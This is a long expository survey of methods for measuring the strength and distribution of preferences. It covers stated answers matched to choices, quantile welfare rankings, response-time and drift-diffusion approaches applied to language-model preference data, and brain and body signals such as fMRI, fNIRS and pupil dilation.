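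Researchers can also use answers without taking them at face value. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) sorts people into types by what they say they would do, and measures behaviour from their actual choices. The answers can be badly exaggerated as long as people of different types answer differently.

Suppose we want to know how many older workers would stop working if everyone were in poor health. 20% are in poor health, and half of those are out of work. That half may overstate the effect of health, because people who get ill may already have been less attached to their jobs. So before anyone's health changes, we ask people how likely they would be to keep working in good and in poor health. We find two equally large types from their answers, keen and reluctant workers, but only a quarter of those who later have poor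 health are keen.

If we can match each person's answers to what they later do, we might find that poor health leaves 20% of keen workers and 60% of reluctant ones out of work. Averaging over the whole population gives

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%.

This requires that, among workers of the same type, those who become ill and those who don't would respond to poor health in the same way on average.

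Often the answers and the choices come from different surveys. We then know that half of the people in poor health are out of work and that a quarter of them are keen, but not which ones stopped working. The implied figure for the whole population can range from 33%, if only reluctant workers stopped, to 67%, if all the keen workers and a third of the reluctant ones did.

| Evidence | Share out of work if everyone were in poor health |
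|---|---|
| Actual choices only | 10–90% |
| Choices and answers from separate surveys | 33–67% |
| The same, if reluctant workers are at least as likely to stop | 33–50% |
| Choices and answers from the same people | 40% |
| The same, but each type contains hidden subtypes | 10–90% |
| The same, if people who sound more reluctant are at least as likely to stop | 17–72% |

The fifth row shows how much the bounds depend on whether the answers distinguish people. Suppose the survey records only whether someone's stated chance of working is above or below 50%. Among those above 50%, the people who fall ill could nearly all be close to 50%, while those who stay healthy are close to 100%. The choices of those who fall ill then reveal nothing about how the healthy would react to poor health. Méango and colleagues prove that in this situation the bounds are as wide as if nobody had answered any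 questions, even when researchers can match answers to choices. The only exceptions are answers for which everyone observed in poor health makes the same decision. Narrowing the bounds requires further assumptions, such as the one in the last row.

Méango and colleagues applied the method to Americans aged 50 to 65. Taken literally, people's answers implied that poor health would raise the share out of work by 24 percentage points. The estimate from actual choices was 16 points, and combining answers and choices for the same people gave 14. Treating the two as if they came from separate surveys gave a range of about 4 to 23 points, allowing for sampling error. People seem to overestimate how strongly they would react to poor health, but their answers still help distinguish one person from another.

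The method identifies how many people would make a choice, not how much better off the choice would make them. But when the circumstance that varies is a price, the method could supply the choice shares needed to calculate losses like those of the cinemas' customers, even if the people who face high prices differ from those who face low ones.

### Ranking policies without averaging

A planner could also judge policies by a quantile of welfare instead of average utility, as Manski and Mullahy (2026) propose in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* The quantile could be the median or the lower quartile, the level that a quarter of the population falls below. Clinical trials already do something similar when they compare median survival times.

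Relabelling everyone's utility in the same way cannot change a ranking by quantiles. In the example with two bell curves, the medians are 1.0 and 0.8, and the first group's median stays higher when each utility x is relabelled as e^(cx), for any positive c. But the planner must choose which quantile to compare. The first group is ahead at the lower quartile (0.33 against −0.21) and behind at the upper quartile (1.67 against 1.81). A planner who chooses a lower quantile is more averse to inequality, and in the limiting case considers only the welfare of the worst-off person.

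A common unit across people is enough for averages, but quantiles require welfare levels that are comparable between people. In the vote between A and B, we know something about how much each person's welfare differs between the options but nothing about its level under either, so we cannot find median welfare under A or B.

For health, Manski and Mullahy assume that a given number of years in full health is worth the same to everyone. Researchers can then ask, for example, whether a person prefers ten years with an illness or five years in full health. If the person prefers ten years with the illness to five healthy years, but prefers six healthy years to both, the state is worth between 0.5 and 0.6 of full health. The person only has to say which option is better, and each answer narrows the interval.

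They illustrate this with a British survey in which 1,200 people valued states of ill health. Two of the states had the same mean value but different quantiles:

| | Unable to walk about or wash and dress, with moderate pain, anxiety and difficulty in usual activities | Moderate difficulty walking, unable to wash and dress, with severe pain and moderate anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.228 | 0.228 |
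| Lower quartile | 0 or below | 0.05–0.15 |
| Median | 0.45–0.55 | 0.35–0.45 |
| Upper quartile | 0.65–0.75 | 0.50–0.60 |

The first state is worse at the lower quartile, where people consider it no better than being dead, and better at the upper quartile. Fewer than 90 people valued each state, so another sample might rank them differently.

The means also depend on how bad people consider the states they rate as worse than death. The survey could not record values below −1, and health economists usually estimate the lower values by assuming values follow a bell curve. A median of about 0.5 stays the same whether the lowest values are −1 or −10.

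That insensitivity is also the main drawback of using quantiles. If a treatment badly harmed the worst-off tenth of patients and affected no one else, the lower quartile and the median would not change. A treatment that helped only people above the median would also leave the median unchanged. In earlier work, Charles Manski suggests breaking such ties by comparing further quantiles in a fixed order. This would detect the improvement, but a small gain at the first quantile would still outweigh any loss at later ones.

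## What do response times reveal about strength of preference?

Ratings are hard to interpret because people may mean different things by the same word. Response times avoid this problem because people don't have to put a feeling into words or numbers, and they are easy to record when people answer on a computer. But people can be slow for many reasons besides a weak preference.

### Close decisions take longer

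People choose faster when one option is much better than the other, which researchers call the chronometric effect. In 1931, W. N. Kellogg showed that people identify the brighter of two lights faster when the difference in brightness is larger. Later experiments found the same pattern in choices between lotteries, between foods, and between money now and money later. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) also cites evidence from outside the laboratory, such as the finding that journal editors take longer over a paper when its quality makes the decision close.

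People take longest to choose between options they value almost equally, even though choosing the worse one would matter least to them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that people need time to discover which option is better, and a small difference is harder to detect.

### Inferring a preference without assuming a form of error

A person may usually pick x even though it is worse on average, if x often seems slightly better but sometimes seems much worse. If the chronometric effect holds, this person picks x slowly and the alternative quickly. Response times can therefore suggest that x is worse on average, which choice shares alone would not reveal.

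Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turned this idea into a condition. A person prefers x to y on average if, for every time t,

share of occasions with x chosen by time t ≥ share of occasions with y chosen by time t.

Response times can show which option has the higher average utility if larger utility differences produce faster choices, and if speed depends on the size of the difference in the same way for both options. When x has been chosen at least as often as y by every response time, differences of any given size or more favour x at least as often as they favour y, so the average difference cannot favour y. The argument needs no other assumptions, so it holds however errors are distributed.

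One of their examples shows that choice shares can mislead. A person chooses between 1 for certain and a lottery that pays 20 with a probability of 1/20, and their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. They choose the lottery only 40% of the time, but its average utility is 0.05 higher because its advantage can be as large as 2.3, while its disadvantage never exceeds 0.83. The fastest choices would all be for the lottery, so the certain payment would not be ahead at every response time, and the condition would not wrongly rank it first.

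The condition is often useful. Benkert and colleagues report that it revealed a preference in slightly more than 60% of the inconsistent choices in one dataset.

If errors are symmetric around the average, response times can also rank options that a person never compared. Suppose someone picks the train over the bus 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, the train's perceived advantage is below zero. By symmetry, the advantage is more than twice its average on another 20% of occasions, and these are the fastest quarter of the train choices. The cutoff time for this quarter is therefore how long the person takes when the advantage is exactly twice the average.

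Now suppose the same person picks the train over the tram 60% of the time. The corresponding point is 40/60, or two thirds, of the way through the train choices. If the response times at these points are 3 seconds for the bus and 2 seconds for the tram, the train's average advantage is smaller over the bus than over the tram, so the person prefers the bus to the tram. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice shares would have implied the opposite, because the model assumes that errors have the same distribution in every comparison.

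### Response times in the vote between A and B

The same reasoning narrows the range in the vote between A and B if speed depends on strength of preference in the same way for all 100 voters. Let D(t) be A's lead at time t, meaning the share of all voters who have chosen A by then minus the share who have chosen B. If c(s) is the time that someone with a utility difference of size s takes to choose, A's average advantage is

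∫ D(c(s)) ds, from s = 0 to s = 1.

This is a weighted average of A's lead at different times. We don't know the weights, because c could be any decreasing function. The sharp bounds on A's average advantage are therefore the lowest and highest values of A's lead, including the zero at the start.

| Time | Chose A so far | Chose B so far | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 5 | 20 | −0.15 |
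| 4 seconds | 25 | 35 | −0.10 |
| End | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |

If the lead stays between −0.15 and 0.20 at every time limit, A's average advantage also lies in that range, and the half-width of the range of possible values falls from 0.5 to 0.175. Each time limit works like a shared but unknown threshold for preferring an option "strongly", and recording response times provides many such thresholds at once.

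If A had led throughout, we could have concluded that A was better on average. But no pattern of response times could show that B was better, because A's lead always ends at 0.20. If everyone had a utility difference close to 1, A's average advantage would be close to 0.20 however quickly B's supporters voted. To conclude that the minority's choice is better on average, we need to know more about how speed depends on strength of preference.

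### Which group is happier?

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, use response times to address Bond and Lang's objection that survey answers do not show how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Suppose a survey asks two groups whether they are happy or unhappy. Liu and Netzer prove that the first group is happier on average if its lead of happy over unhappy answers is at least as large as the second group's at every time. Under a stricter condition, the first group has at least as many happy answers and no more unhappy ones at every time. It then has a larger share of people above every level of happiness, so relabelling the scale cannot reverse the ranking.

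To test whether the chronometric effect occurs in surveys, Liu and Netzer recruited 8,007 Americans online in 2022 and kept 7,468 after checks. Participants answered questions about happiness, satisfaction with work and social life, trust, politics, patience and willingness to take risks. Half chose between two answers to each question and half chose among three. They then answered a follow-up question. For example, those who had chosen "rather happy" said whether they were very or moderately happy. To allow for people who are generally fast or slow, Liu and Netzer divided each response time by the time the same person took to state their marital status.

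In all 28 comparisons, people who gave the more extreme follow-up answer had answered the original question faster on average, and 25 of these differences were significant at the 1% level. When Liu and Netzer excluded the roughly 40% of participants with suspiciously similar internet addresses, 23 differences were still significant at that level.

The size of the effect depends on whether answers are compared across people or within the same person. Across all participants, those who gave the more extreme follow-up answer had taken about 36% less time. Among answers from the same person, the gap was only about 10%. Some of the larger gap may therefore come from people who tend to answer quickly and choose extreme answers regardless of how strongly they feel.

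Response times supported some conventional findings and cast doubt on others:

- People with middle incomes were happier than people with low incomes, and the data fitted even the stricter condition.
- The data rejected both conditions for the claim that people with high incomes were happier than those with middle incomes.
- Men were happier than women on average, although a standard model found no significant difference. A group of men who quickly answered "unhappy" cast doubt on the stricter condition.
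- For patience, the data often rejected the ranking that a standard model would give.

These tests assume that a condition holds and check whether the data contradict it, so passing one is weaker evidence for the condition than failing one is against it. Liu and Netzer conclude that the conventional models are broadly right about which group ranks higher, with some exceptions.

Response times did not help in the version with three answers, where neither condition held in any comparison. Someone in the middle category who becomes happier moves away from the boundary with "unhappy" but towards the boundary with "happy", so a slow answer could mean that they are near either boundary. A survey with only two answers and recorded response times can therefore show more about differences between groups than one with three answers.

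The condition for average happiness also assumes that people with equally strong feelings take equally long to answer "happy" and "unhappy". Participants almost always gave the higher answer faster. Either happiness is skewed or unhappy people answer more slowly, and we cannot tell which from response times alone. The stricter condition avoids this problem because it does not require comparing the speed of happy and unhappy answers.

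### What must we know about speed?

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Benkert and colleagues give a general rule for what response times can show. Choices and response times together reveal the distribution of utility differences, but the scale may be stretched because the relationship between preference strength and response speed is unknown. A property of the distribution is detectable if it holds under every stretching that the researchers' assumptions allow.

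| What researchers assume about speed | What choices and times can show |
|---|---|
| It depends on strength in the same way for both options | Which option is better on average, if it leads throughout |
| It depends on strength in the same way for both groups | Whether one group has more people above every level |
| Both of the above | Which group has the higher average, if its lead is larger throughout |
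| They know exactly how it depends on strength | The whole distribution of utility differences |

Their method can also correct for defaults. In the pension example, choices alone showed only that between 40% and 90% of employees preferred enrolment, assuming nobody rejected a default they preferred. If the two defaults distort choices equally in opposite directions, an indifferent employee takes the same time to accept either one. Employees who accept a default faster than that prefer it, so the shares who have accepted each default by that time must add up to 100%. If this happens when 30% have declined under the opt-in policy and 70% have enrolled under the automatic one, then 70% truly prefer enrolment.

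Benkert and colleagues tested the response-time method in an experiment about Covid vaccination with about 600 people. The share who declined the vaccine was 34.2% when the default was no appointment, 30.3% when the default was an appointment, and 33.5% when there was no default. The response-time method predicted 33.8% for the group with no default. A simple average of the two default groups gave 32.3%, and Goldin and Reck's method, without data on personal characteristics, gave 31.5%. But the default had so little effect that even the worst prediction was off by just two percentage points. When they redrew the sample 5,000 times, the response-time method gave the best prediction in 57% of cases.

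Another test asked people whether it is acceptable to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. People who answer no slowly should be closer to indifferent than those who answer no quickly, and so more likely to switch to yes if the action becomes easier to accept. Benkert and colleagues used answers and response times to predict which groups would change their answers most if saving the five required only pulling a lever. They made predictions for eight of nine pairs of groups, and all eight were correct.

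Evidence on money and happiness was less decisive. The data did not contradict the condition for each extra dollar adding less happiness than the last, and clearly rejected the reverse condition, for each extra dollar adding more. This does not strictly rule out that each extra dollar adds more happiness, because that can be true even when the reverse condition fails.

The chronometric effect can also fail when some comparisons are more complex than others. Amos Tversky pointed out that people find it easy to choose between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. They choose quickly because one option is obviously better, even if only by a dollar. Pairs of language model responses could cause the same problem. A reader may spot a trivial spelling mistake at once but need minutes to find a dangerous error in medical advice. Judging by response times, the spelling mistake would seem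 to matter more.

Benkert and colleagues add that some people may answer by instinct and others after reflection. Dividing a person's response time by the time they take on a simple question does not correct for this difference, or for cases where a difficult question confuses one group more than another.

### The drift-diffusion model

To learn how large an average preference is, we need a specific model of how speed depends on strength. Psychologists most often use the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person starts with no evidence for either option. Evidence then accumulates at an average rate v, the utility difference between A and B, with random fluctuations of variance 1 per unit of time. The person chooses A when the total reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. A more cautious person has a larger b.

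The model implies that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2·b·v)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b. Choices depend only on the product b·v, so unlimited choices cannot distinguish a careful person with a weak preference from a hasty person with a strong one. Response times can, because the average time is

b·tanh(b·v) / v,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

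| Utility difference v | Boundary b | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

The second and fourth rows have the same choice probabilities, but the person in the fourth row takes four times as long to choose. Response times also remain informative when preferences are strong. If v rises from 2 to 4 with b = 1, the chance of choosing the better option rises by less than two percentage points, while the average time falls by almost half.

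If one person faces the same choice many times, v and b are easy to recover. The difference between the two choice shares, divided by the average time, equals v/b. In the fourth row this is 0.76/3.05 = 0.25, and the choice share implies that b·v = 1, so v = 0.5 and b = 2.

### When each person answers only once

Developers often have one comparison from each of many anonymous people. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to find the average utility difference in this case. They let v vary freely between people but assume everyone has the same boundary b.

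In the earlier population, where 20% prefer A by 1 and 80% prefer B by 0.1, A wins about half of all comparisons when β = 5 (so b = 2.5), and choices alone suggest a tie. But the people with the strong preference take 2.5 units of time on average, while the others take 6.1. Giving quick choices more weight should therefore break the tie, but it is difficult to work out exactly how much more weight they should get.

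Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and multiply each by a weight w that depends on the response time. For a person with utility difference v, the +1s and −1s average tanh(b·v). In the drift-diffusion model, this person's choice is independent of how long it takes. Their weighted choices therefore average exactly v if

average of w = v / tanh(b·v).

Echenique and colleagues prove that only one smooth weighting of response times satisfies this for every v. This weighting is almost exactly b/t − 1/b for times below about b²/2, and falls quickly towards zero for longer times.

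| Response time, if b = 1 | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

In the tied population, the average weight is 1.01 for people who feel strongly and 0.41 for the others. The weighted choices then average 0.12 in favour of A, which is the true average advantage. The weights exactly correct for the logistic curve's flattening, which biases win rates. Each person's expected contribution is their own v, so the expected average is correct however preferences vary across the population.

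Weighting answers by speed increases sampling error, because a few very fast answers get so much weight. When most people are close to indifferent, the weighted average needs about three times as many people as an estimate from choices alone to reach the same precision. Removing the bias is worth the extra sampling error when disagreements are strong and the sample is large.

### Finding the boundary

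The weights depend on b, which developers do not know. Echenique and colleagues estimate b from the fastest responses. Over a very short time, random fluctuations move the evidence much further than a preference does, so the frequency of very fast answers depends mainly on how far away the boundary is, and hardly at all on what people want.

Let L(λ) be the average of exp(−λ × response time) over all responses. When λ is large, only the fastest responses make a noticeable contribution, and −ln L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b. The approach is slow, so they combine two values of λ in a more accurate formula:

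estimated b = [ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)] / √(2λ).

For example, if b = 1, v = 1 and λ = 8, the simple formula gives 0.75 and the improved one gives 0.98. A larger λ would be more accurate with unlimited data, but in a real sample too few responses are fast enough. In the experiments, λ grows less than threefold when the sample grows from a thousand responses to a million, so the remaining error shrinks slowly.

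With more than two options, Echenique and colleagues assume that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with different weights for each person. Ordinary regression of the weighted choices on the differences in features then estimates the average person's weights. As the sample grows, these estimates approach the true averages and the chosen response becomes as good as the best available, so distortion falls to 1. When β = 5, no method can guarantee distortion below 2.5 from choices alone.

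Under these assumptions, average utility is point identified with unlimited data, so the half-width is zero. The result doesn't establish how large a sample is needed to achieve a given distortion.

Related methods make other assumptions or have other aims. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan's 2025 framework treats the boundary as known, in which case the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Echenique and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues' 2024 work on linear bandits, in which a system learns as it decides what to try next, and Sawarni and colleagues' 2025 work on training preference models with response times. They believe theirs is the first method to recover the average preference of anonymous people who want different things when the boundary is unknown.

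### How much did it help with real choices?

In simulations that followed the drift-diffusion model, the new method's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the standard method's stopped falling. Echenique and colleagues then used 13,793 choices that 98 people had made between a smaller reward today and a reward of 10 between a day and a year later. They described each choice by how much larger the later reward was and how long the person would have to wait for it.

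They first used participants' identities to fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, and averaged the fitted weights to get the target. They then sampled up to 5,000 choices without identities and measured how closely each method matched the target's direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | Cosine similarity to the target | Angle from the target |
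|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 0.993–0.994 | About 6.5° |
| Choices and response times | About 0.998 | About 3.6° |

Adding response times helps only a little because the ranking inferred from choices alone was already close to the target. If pairs of options differed in every direction equally often, the ranking from choices alone would disagree with the target on 3.6% of pairs, and adding response times would reduce this to 2%.

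The target is also imperfect because it comes from choices alone. A person's fitted weights are their true weights multiplied by 2b, where b is their boundary, so cautious people count for more in the average. The target matches the true average preference only if everyone has the same boundary, which is the assumption that most needs testing. The test also cannot show whether response times correctly measure strength of preference, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the weight vector. It does show that response times can replace some of the information lost when nobody records who made each choice.

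### Boundaries, speed, distraction and reading

If boundaries differ between people, the estimate of b approaches the lowest one in the population. Suppose half the people have a boundary of 1, the other half are more cautious and have a boundary of 2, and preferences are weak. The method then uses weights designed for a boundary of 1, which gives the cautious half only about a tenth of the influence it should have. If cautious people tend to prefer A and hasty people B, the method could select B even when A is better on average. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people who used the same interface or did the same task. This does not correct for differences within a group, which can't be measured from one answer per person.

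Differences in general speed make it hard to compare strength of preference between people. Someone who thinks four times as fast makes each choice with the same probability, but in the model they are indistinguishable from a person with twice the utility difference and half the boundary. A method that uses unadjusted response times therefore treats fast thinkers as people who care more. Dividing each person's response times by the time they take to answer a simple question, as Liu and Netzer do, could correct for general speed but not for caution.

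There is also evidence against the model's prediction that, for a given utility difference, which option a person chooses is independent of how long they take to choose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that in tasks with an objectively right answer, mistakes are often slower than correct answers. A boundary that moves closer over time can explain this, but the weights are based on a fixed boundary.

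Occasional distraction does less damage. If a random 10% of people leave their desks for a long time before answering, their answers get almost no weight, so the estimated average shrinks by about 10% but keeps its sign. Accidental clicks are more harmful because they are fast. With b = 1, a click at 0.1 has the same weight as nine answers at 0.5, and many such clicks would also make the boundary look closer than it is. If people who rush tend to click the response on the left, developers need to randomize the order.

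Reading time is a greater concern for language models, whose responses can take minutes to read. Even a short delay before a person starts to weigh the options distorts the estimate of b. In the example above, adding a delay of 0.1 to every response time raises the estimate from 0.98 to 1.58. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula with three values of λ that removes the effect of a delay of any length, if the delay is the same for everyone.

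Reading time varies with the text and the reader. One suggestion is to add the length of a response to the model as another feature that affects how fast evidence accumulates. But such a feature pushes people towards one of the two options, whereas long texts delay the decision whichever option people choose. Standard datasets of language model comparisons do not yet include response times, so developers cannot use them to check how serious these problems are.

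## What do brain and body measurements add?

Response times are available only when people choose, but researchers can record brain activity, pupil size or sweating while someone merely looks at an option. These signals could therefore provide evidence about options nobody has yet had the chance to choose.

### From a signal to a utility difference

The simplest model of such a signal is a straight line:

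signal = a + b × utility + noise.

Here a is the signal's level when utility is zero, and b is how much the signal rises for each unit of utility. Both may differ between people. If we subtract a person's signal for B from their signal for A, a cancels out, leaving b times the utility difference, plus noise. If we then divide this by the same person's signal difference between B and a third option, C, b cancels out too. Without noise, we could therefore use the signal to learn how a person's utility differences compare with each other, which we can also learn from choices among lotteries. To compare one person's utility differences with another's, we have to know b for both people.

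Suppose someone's signal is 0.3 higher for A than for B, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1. The error in the difference is at most 0.2, so b times the utility difference is between 0.1 and 0.5, where b is the change in signal per unit of utility. If b = 1, that is also the range for the utility difference. If we know only that b is between 0.5 and 2, the utility difference could be as low as 0.1/2 = 0.05 or as high as 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the half-width of its range rises from 0.2 to 0.475. Averaging many readings could remove the noise, but the utility difference could still be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.6 because b would still be uncertain.

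Suppose we measure all 100 voters often enough for the noise to average out. The signal is 0.2 higher for A than for B in each of A's 60 supporters, and 0.5 higher for B than for A in each of B's 40 supporters.

| What we know about b | Lowest average advantage of A | Highest | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 1 for everyone | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |
| It is the same for everyone, but unknown | −0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |
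| It differs between people, from 0.5 to 2 | −0.34 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| It differs between people and is unknown | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

If everyone has the same b, B is better on average whatever the value of b. (In the second row, b must be at least 0.5, because otherwise B's supporters would have utility differences above 1.) If b differs between people, we can no longer be sure that B is better. As with private rating scales, these differences matter less if they are unrelated to what people want. The average signal difference, −0.08, then equals the average b times the average utility difference, so it has the same sign as the average utility difference.

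That assumption may be easier to defend for brain scans than for ratings. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, explain that scanners measure blood flow, which responds more strongly to brain activity in some people than in others. Researchers usually treat this variation as a technical feature of scanning. But if older people's blood flow responded less strongly and they tended to favour B, scans would understate how good B was.

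The slope can also change within one person. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) describe how the brain divides the value of each option by a factor that depends on all the options available. If adding an excellent third option doubles that factor, the difference between the signals for options A and B halves, even though neither option has become better or worse.

### How well do brain scans predict choices?

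Webb and colleagues applied the straight-line model to an earlier experiment that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Twelve people saw 20 items in the scanner, 11 times each. They later chose between every pair of items twice.

The larger the difference in signal between two items, the more likely people were to choose the item with the stronger signal, and the less likely they were to switch when they saw the pair again. The size of the signal therefore contained information about strength of preference. But measurement error made up over 95% of the variance in the model, even after the 11 readings for each item were averaged. This error makes the signal look less closely related to choice than it is. Partly correcting for it made the estimated effect about five times as large.

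Five of the items were lottery tickets with a 50% chance of winning a prize between $10 and $30, and people reliably chose the bigger prizes over the $10 one. Without the correction, the model predicted that a bigger prize would raise demand by only 2% or 5%, depending on the brain region. With the correction, it predicted increases of about 10% and 20%.

The scans predicted 58–60% of choices, even though Webb and colleagues tested the model on the same choices they had used to fit it. Price and Amazon star ratings, which don't vary between people, predicted about 65%. Combining them with the scans raised this to about 70%, so the scans contained some extra information about individual tastes.

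Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) ran a harder test in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*. They scanned people's brains while showing them pictures of 100 snacks, without telling them that they would later choose between the snacks. Of the 35 participants, 27 kept their heads still enough for usable scans.

The first ten participants saw the same snacks in several pairs, and the model seemed to predict well over 80% of their choices. Smith and colleagues realised that it could identify individual snacks from chance patterns in the scans and infer their ranking from the other choices. They therefore showed the remaining 17 people each snack in only one pair, and the model predicted 61% of their choices correctly. For nine of these people, it was right 68% of the time and its probabilities were fairly accurate, but for the other eight it was right 54% of the time and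 its probabilities were useless.

Group averages were easier to predict. With data from all 27 people, the model was right 73% of the time about whether a snack's average rating was above or below the median. When Smith and colleagues fitted the model to one group and applied it to another, the success rate fell to 60%, although the model's average confidence was 80%. This could be because slopes differ between people or because the model was fitted too closely to a small sample. Asking people worked much better. The ratings they gave after choosing agreed with 85–90% of their choices.

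### Using a weak signal to keep people honest

A signal can be useful even if it is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. When a group decides whether to pay for something they will all share, such as a security guard, members have a reason to understate how much they value it so that others pay more. Economists have proved that no rule based only on what people report can always make the best decision, reward honesty, cover the cost exactly and leave nobody worse off for taking part.

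Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, got around this result by adding brain scans. In each round, they told each participant how much a shared project was worth to that person, either a low amount ($0–2) or a high one ($8–10). A computer program used the scan to predict whether the value was low or high, and participants paid a higher tax if the value they reported didn't match the prediction.

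As a simplified example, suppose lying saves someone $4 and a mismatch costs $25. If the program is right 60% of the time, liars pay the penalty 60% of the time and honest people pay it 40% of the time. Lying therefore adds $5 to the expected penalty, more than the $4 it saves.

The program guessed correctly 60% of the time in a trial with 14 people and 56% of the time in the main experiment with ten. Participants still reported honestly in almost every round, and the group achieved 93% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 23% under the best rule without scans. Their honesty depended on believing the program was accurate enough, and on average they guessed that it was right 64% of the time. Honest reports narrowed the possible range for each person's value from $0–$10 to a span of $2, which the scans alone could not have done.

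This success may not carry over to values that people form for themselves. The researchers assigned the values and displayed them on a screen, so the program may have detected a reaction to seeing a large number. When Caltech announced the results, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined scanning a random sample of people instead of holding a vote on a new highway. That would be much more demanding, because it requires either the same slope for everyone or slopes unrelated to how people feel about the highway.

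### Pupils and skin

Brain scanners are expensive, and people have to lie still in them. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that pupil dilation or facial muscle activity could work in their tax scheme, since the scheme needs only a signal that is informative about value. Smith and colleagues say that pupil dilation and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, are easier to measure than brain activity. Neither experiment tested these signals.

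Pupils and sweat glands respond to excitement of any kind, so the same reading can accompany delight or dread. This is less of a problem if we also observe a choice, which shows which option the person prefers. But pupils also widen in dim light and during mental effort, and some people sweat more easily than others. Researchers can control the lighting and compare each reading with others from the same person, but they still don't know how much utility a given change in the readings represents.

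### Training AI systems with brain signals

Researchers have begun to use such signals as feedback for machine learning. Earlier work mostly used the electrical signals the brain produces when a person notices an error, which show only whether something seemed wrong. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, tried to detect finer differences with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). In this method, a headband shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow.

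In one experiment, 25 people watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. Classifiers used signals recorded from them to estimate how well the system was performing. The classifiers' F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier, was 67% with two grades of performance and 46% with three. Adding a little data from the person being tested raised these scores by 17% and 41%, which suggests that the relationship between signal and performance differs from person to person.

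In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube and put it down elsewhere. Adding the decoded brain signals to the reward made little or no difference, but adding them to the robot's estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring made it learn faster. The gains shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the signals, so the brain data seem to have helped.

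However, the researchers trained the classifiers to recognise how close each action was to those of systems already good at the task, not whether it was what the participants wanted. They acknowledge that these labels may not match the participants' own judgments. If a participant preferred a slow, careful robot, the labels would still count fast, efficient movements as good. The researchers also set the feedback's scale in the straight-line model themselves, rather than deriving it from the brain data. For each grade, the method adds a preset amount, adjusts it for the classifier's confidence and multiplies the result by a factor they choose.

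### Do these signals measure anything that choices do not?

Most researchers who want to measure value in the brain check their signals by predicting choices, but this check cannot reveal b, the change in signal per unit of utility. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A are β times the utility difference, so comparing them with the signal difference yields only the ratio β/b. A ratio of 5 fits both b = 1 with β = 5 and b = 2 with β = 10, but every utility difference is half as large in the second case. Webb and colleagues likewise had to fix the amount of randomness in choices at 1 before they could estimate the effect of the signal.

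Brain and body measurements that predict choices more accurately also reproduce more of the mistakes in those choices. For example, an employee may stay in a pension plan only because it is the default. A measurement that correctly predicts this is not evidence that the plan is good for the employee.

The signal may also reflect wanting (the motivation to get something) instead of liking (the pleasure of having it). A smoker, for example, can crave a cigarette but barely enjoy it. Suppose A's 60 supporters want A more than B by 0.5 but would enjoy it more by only 0.1, while B's 40 supporters want B more than A by 0.4 and would enjoy it more by the same amount. A signal of wanting would then favour A by an average of 0.14, even though people would enjoy B more by an average of 0.10.

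Brain activity before a choice is especially likely to reflect wanting. Izuma (2009) reports that people donated more often when others were watching, and that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, was especially high before they donated in public. He interprets this activity as "decision utility", the value that drives a choice. The activity doesn't show whether the donors were glad afterwards. Measuring activity when people receive something, rather than when they choose it, would come closer to measuring liking, but researchers would still need evidence that the activity reflects pleasure.

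Smith and colleagues have a partial reply. They use "revealing preferences" to mean predicting what people would choose, so a signal only has to work where choice data are missing or poor. They accept that such predictions assume a stable relationship between signals and choices, but argue that repeated success in similar situations can make this assumption reasonable. Researchers could also calibrate a signal on careful, well-informed choices and then use it where people are prone to mistakes, although it may measure something else when people are confused or tempted.

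Brain measurements might also show why choices are inconsistent. Suppose a commuter takes the train on 70% of days and the bus on the rest. If the value of each option varies from day to day and the commuter always picks the better one, the bus trips do not reduce welfare. If the train is always better, every bus trip is a mistake. Both explanations fit the 70/30 split, but measurements at several stages of a decision could distinguish between them. Webb and colleagues could not make this distinction with their own data, but they cite research on perception suggesting that less than 10% of the randomness arises after the brain has assessed the options. Even with such measurements, we would have to assume that the brain's assessment at that moment is the right measure of welfare.

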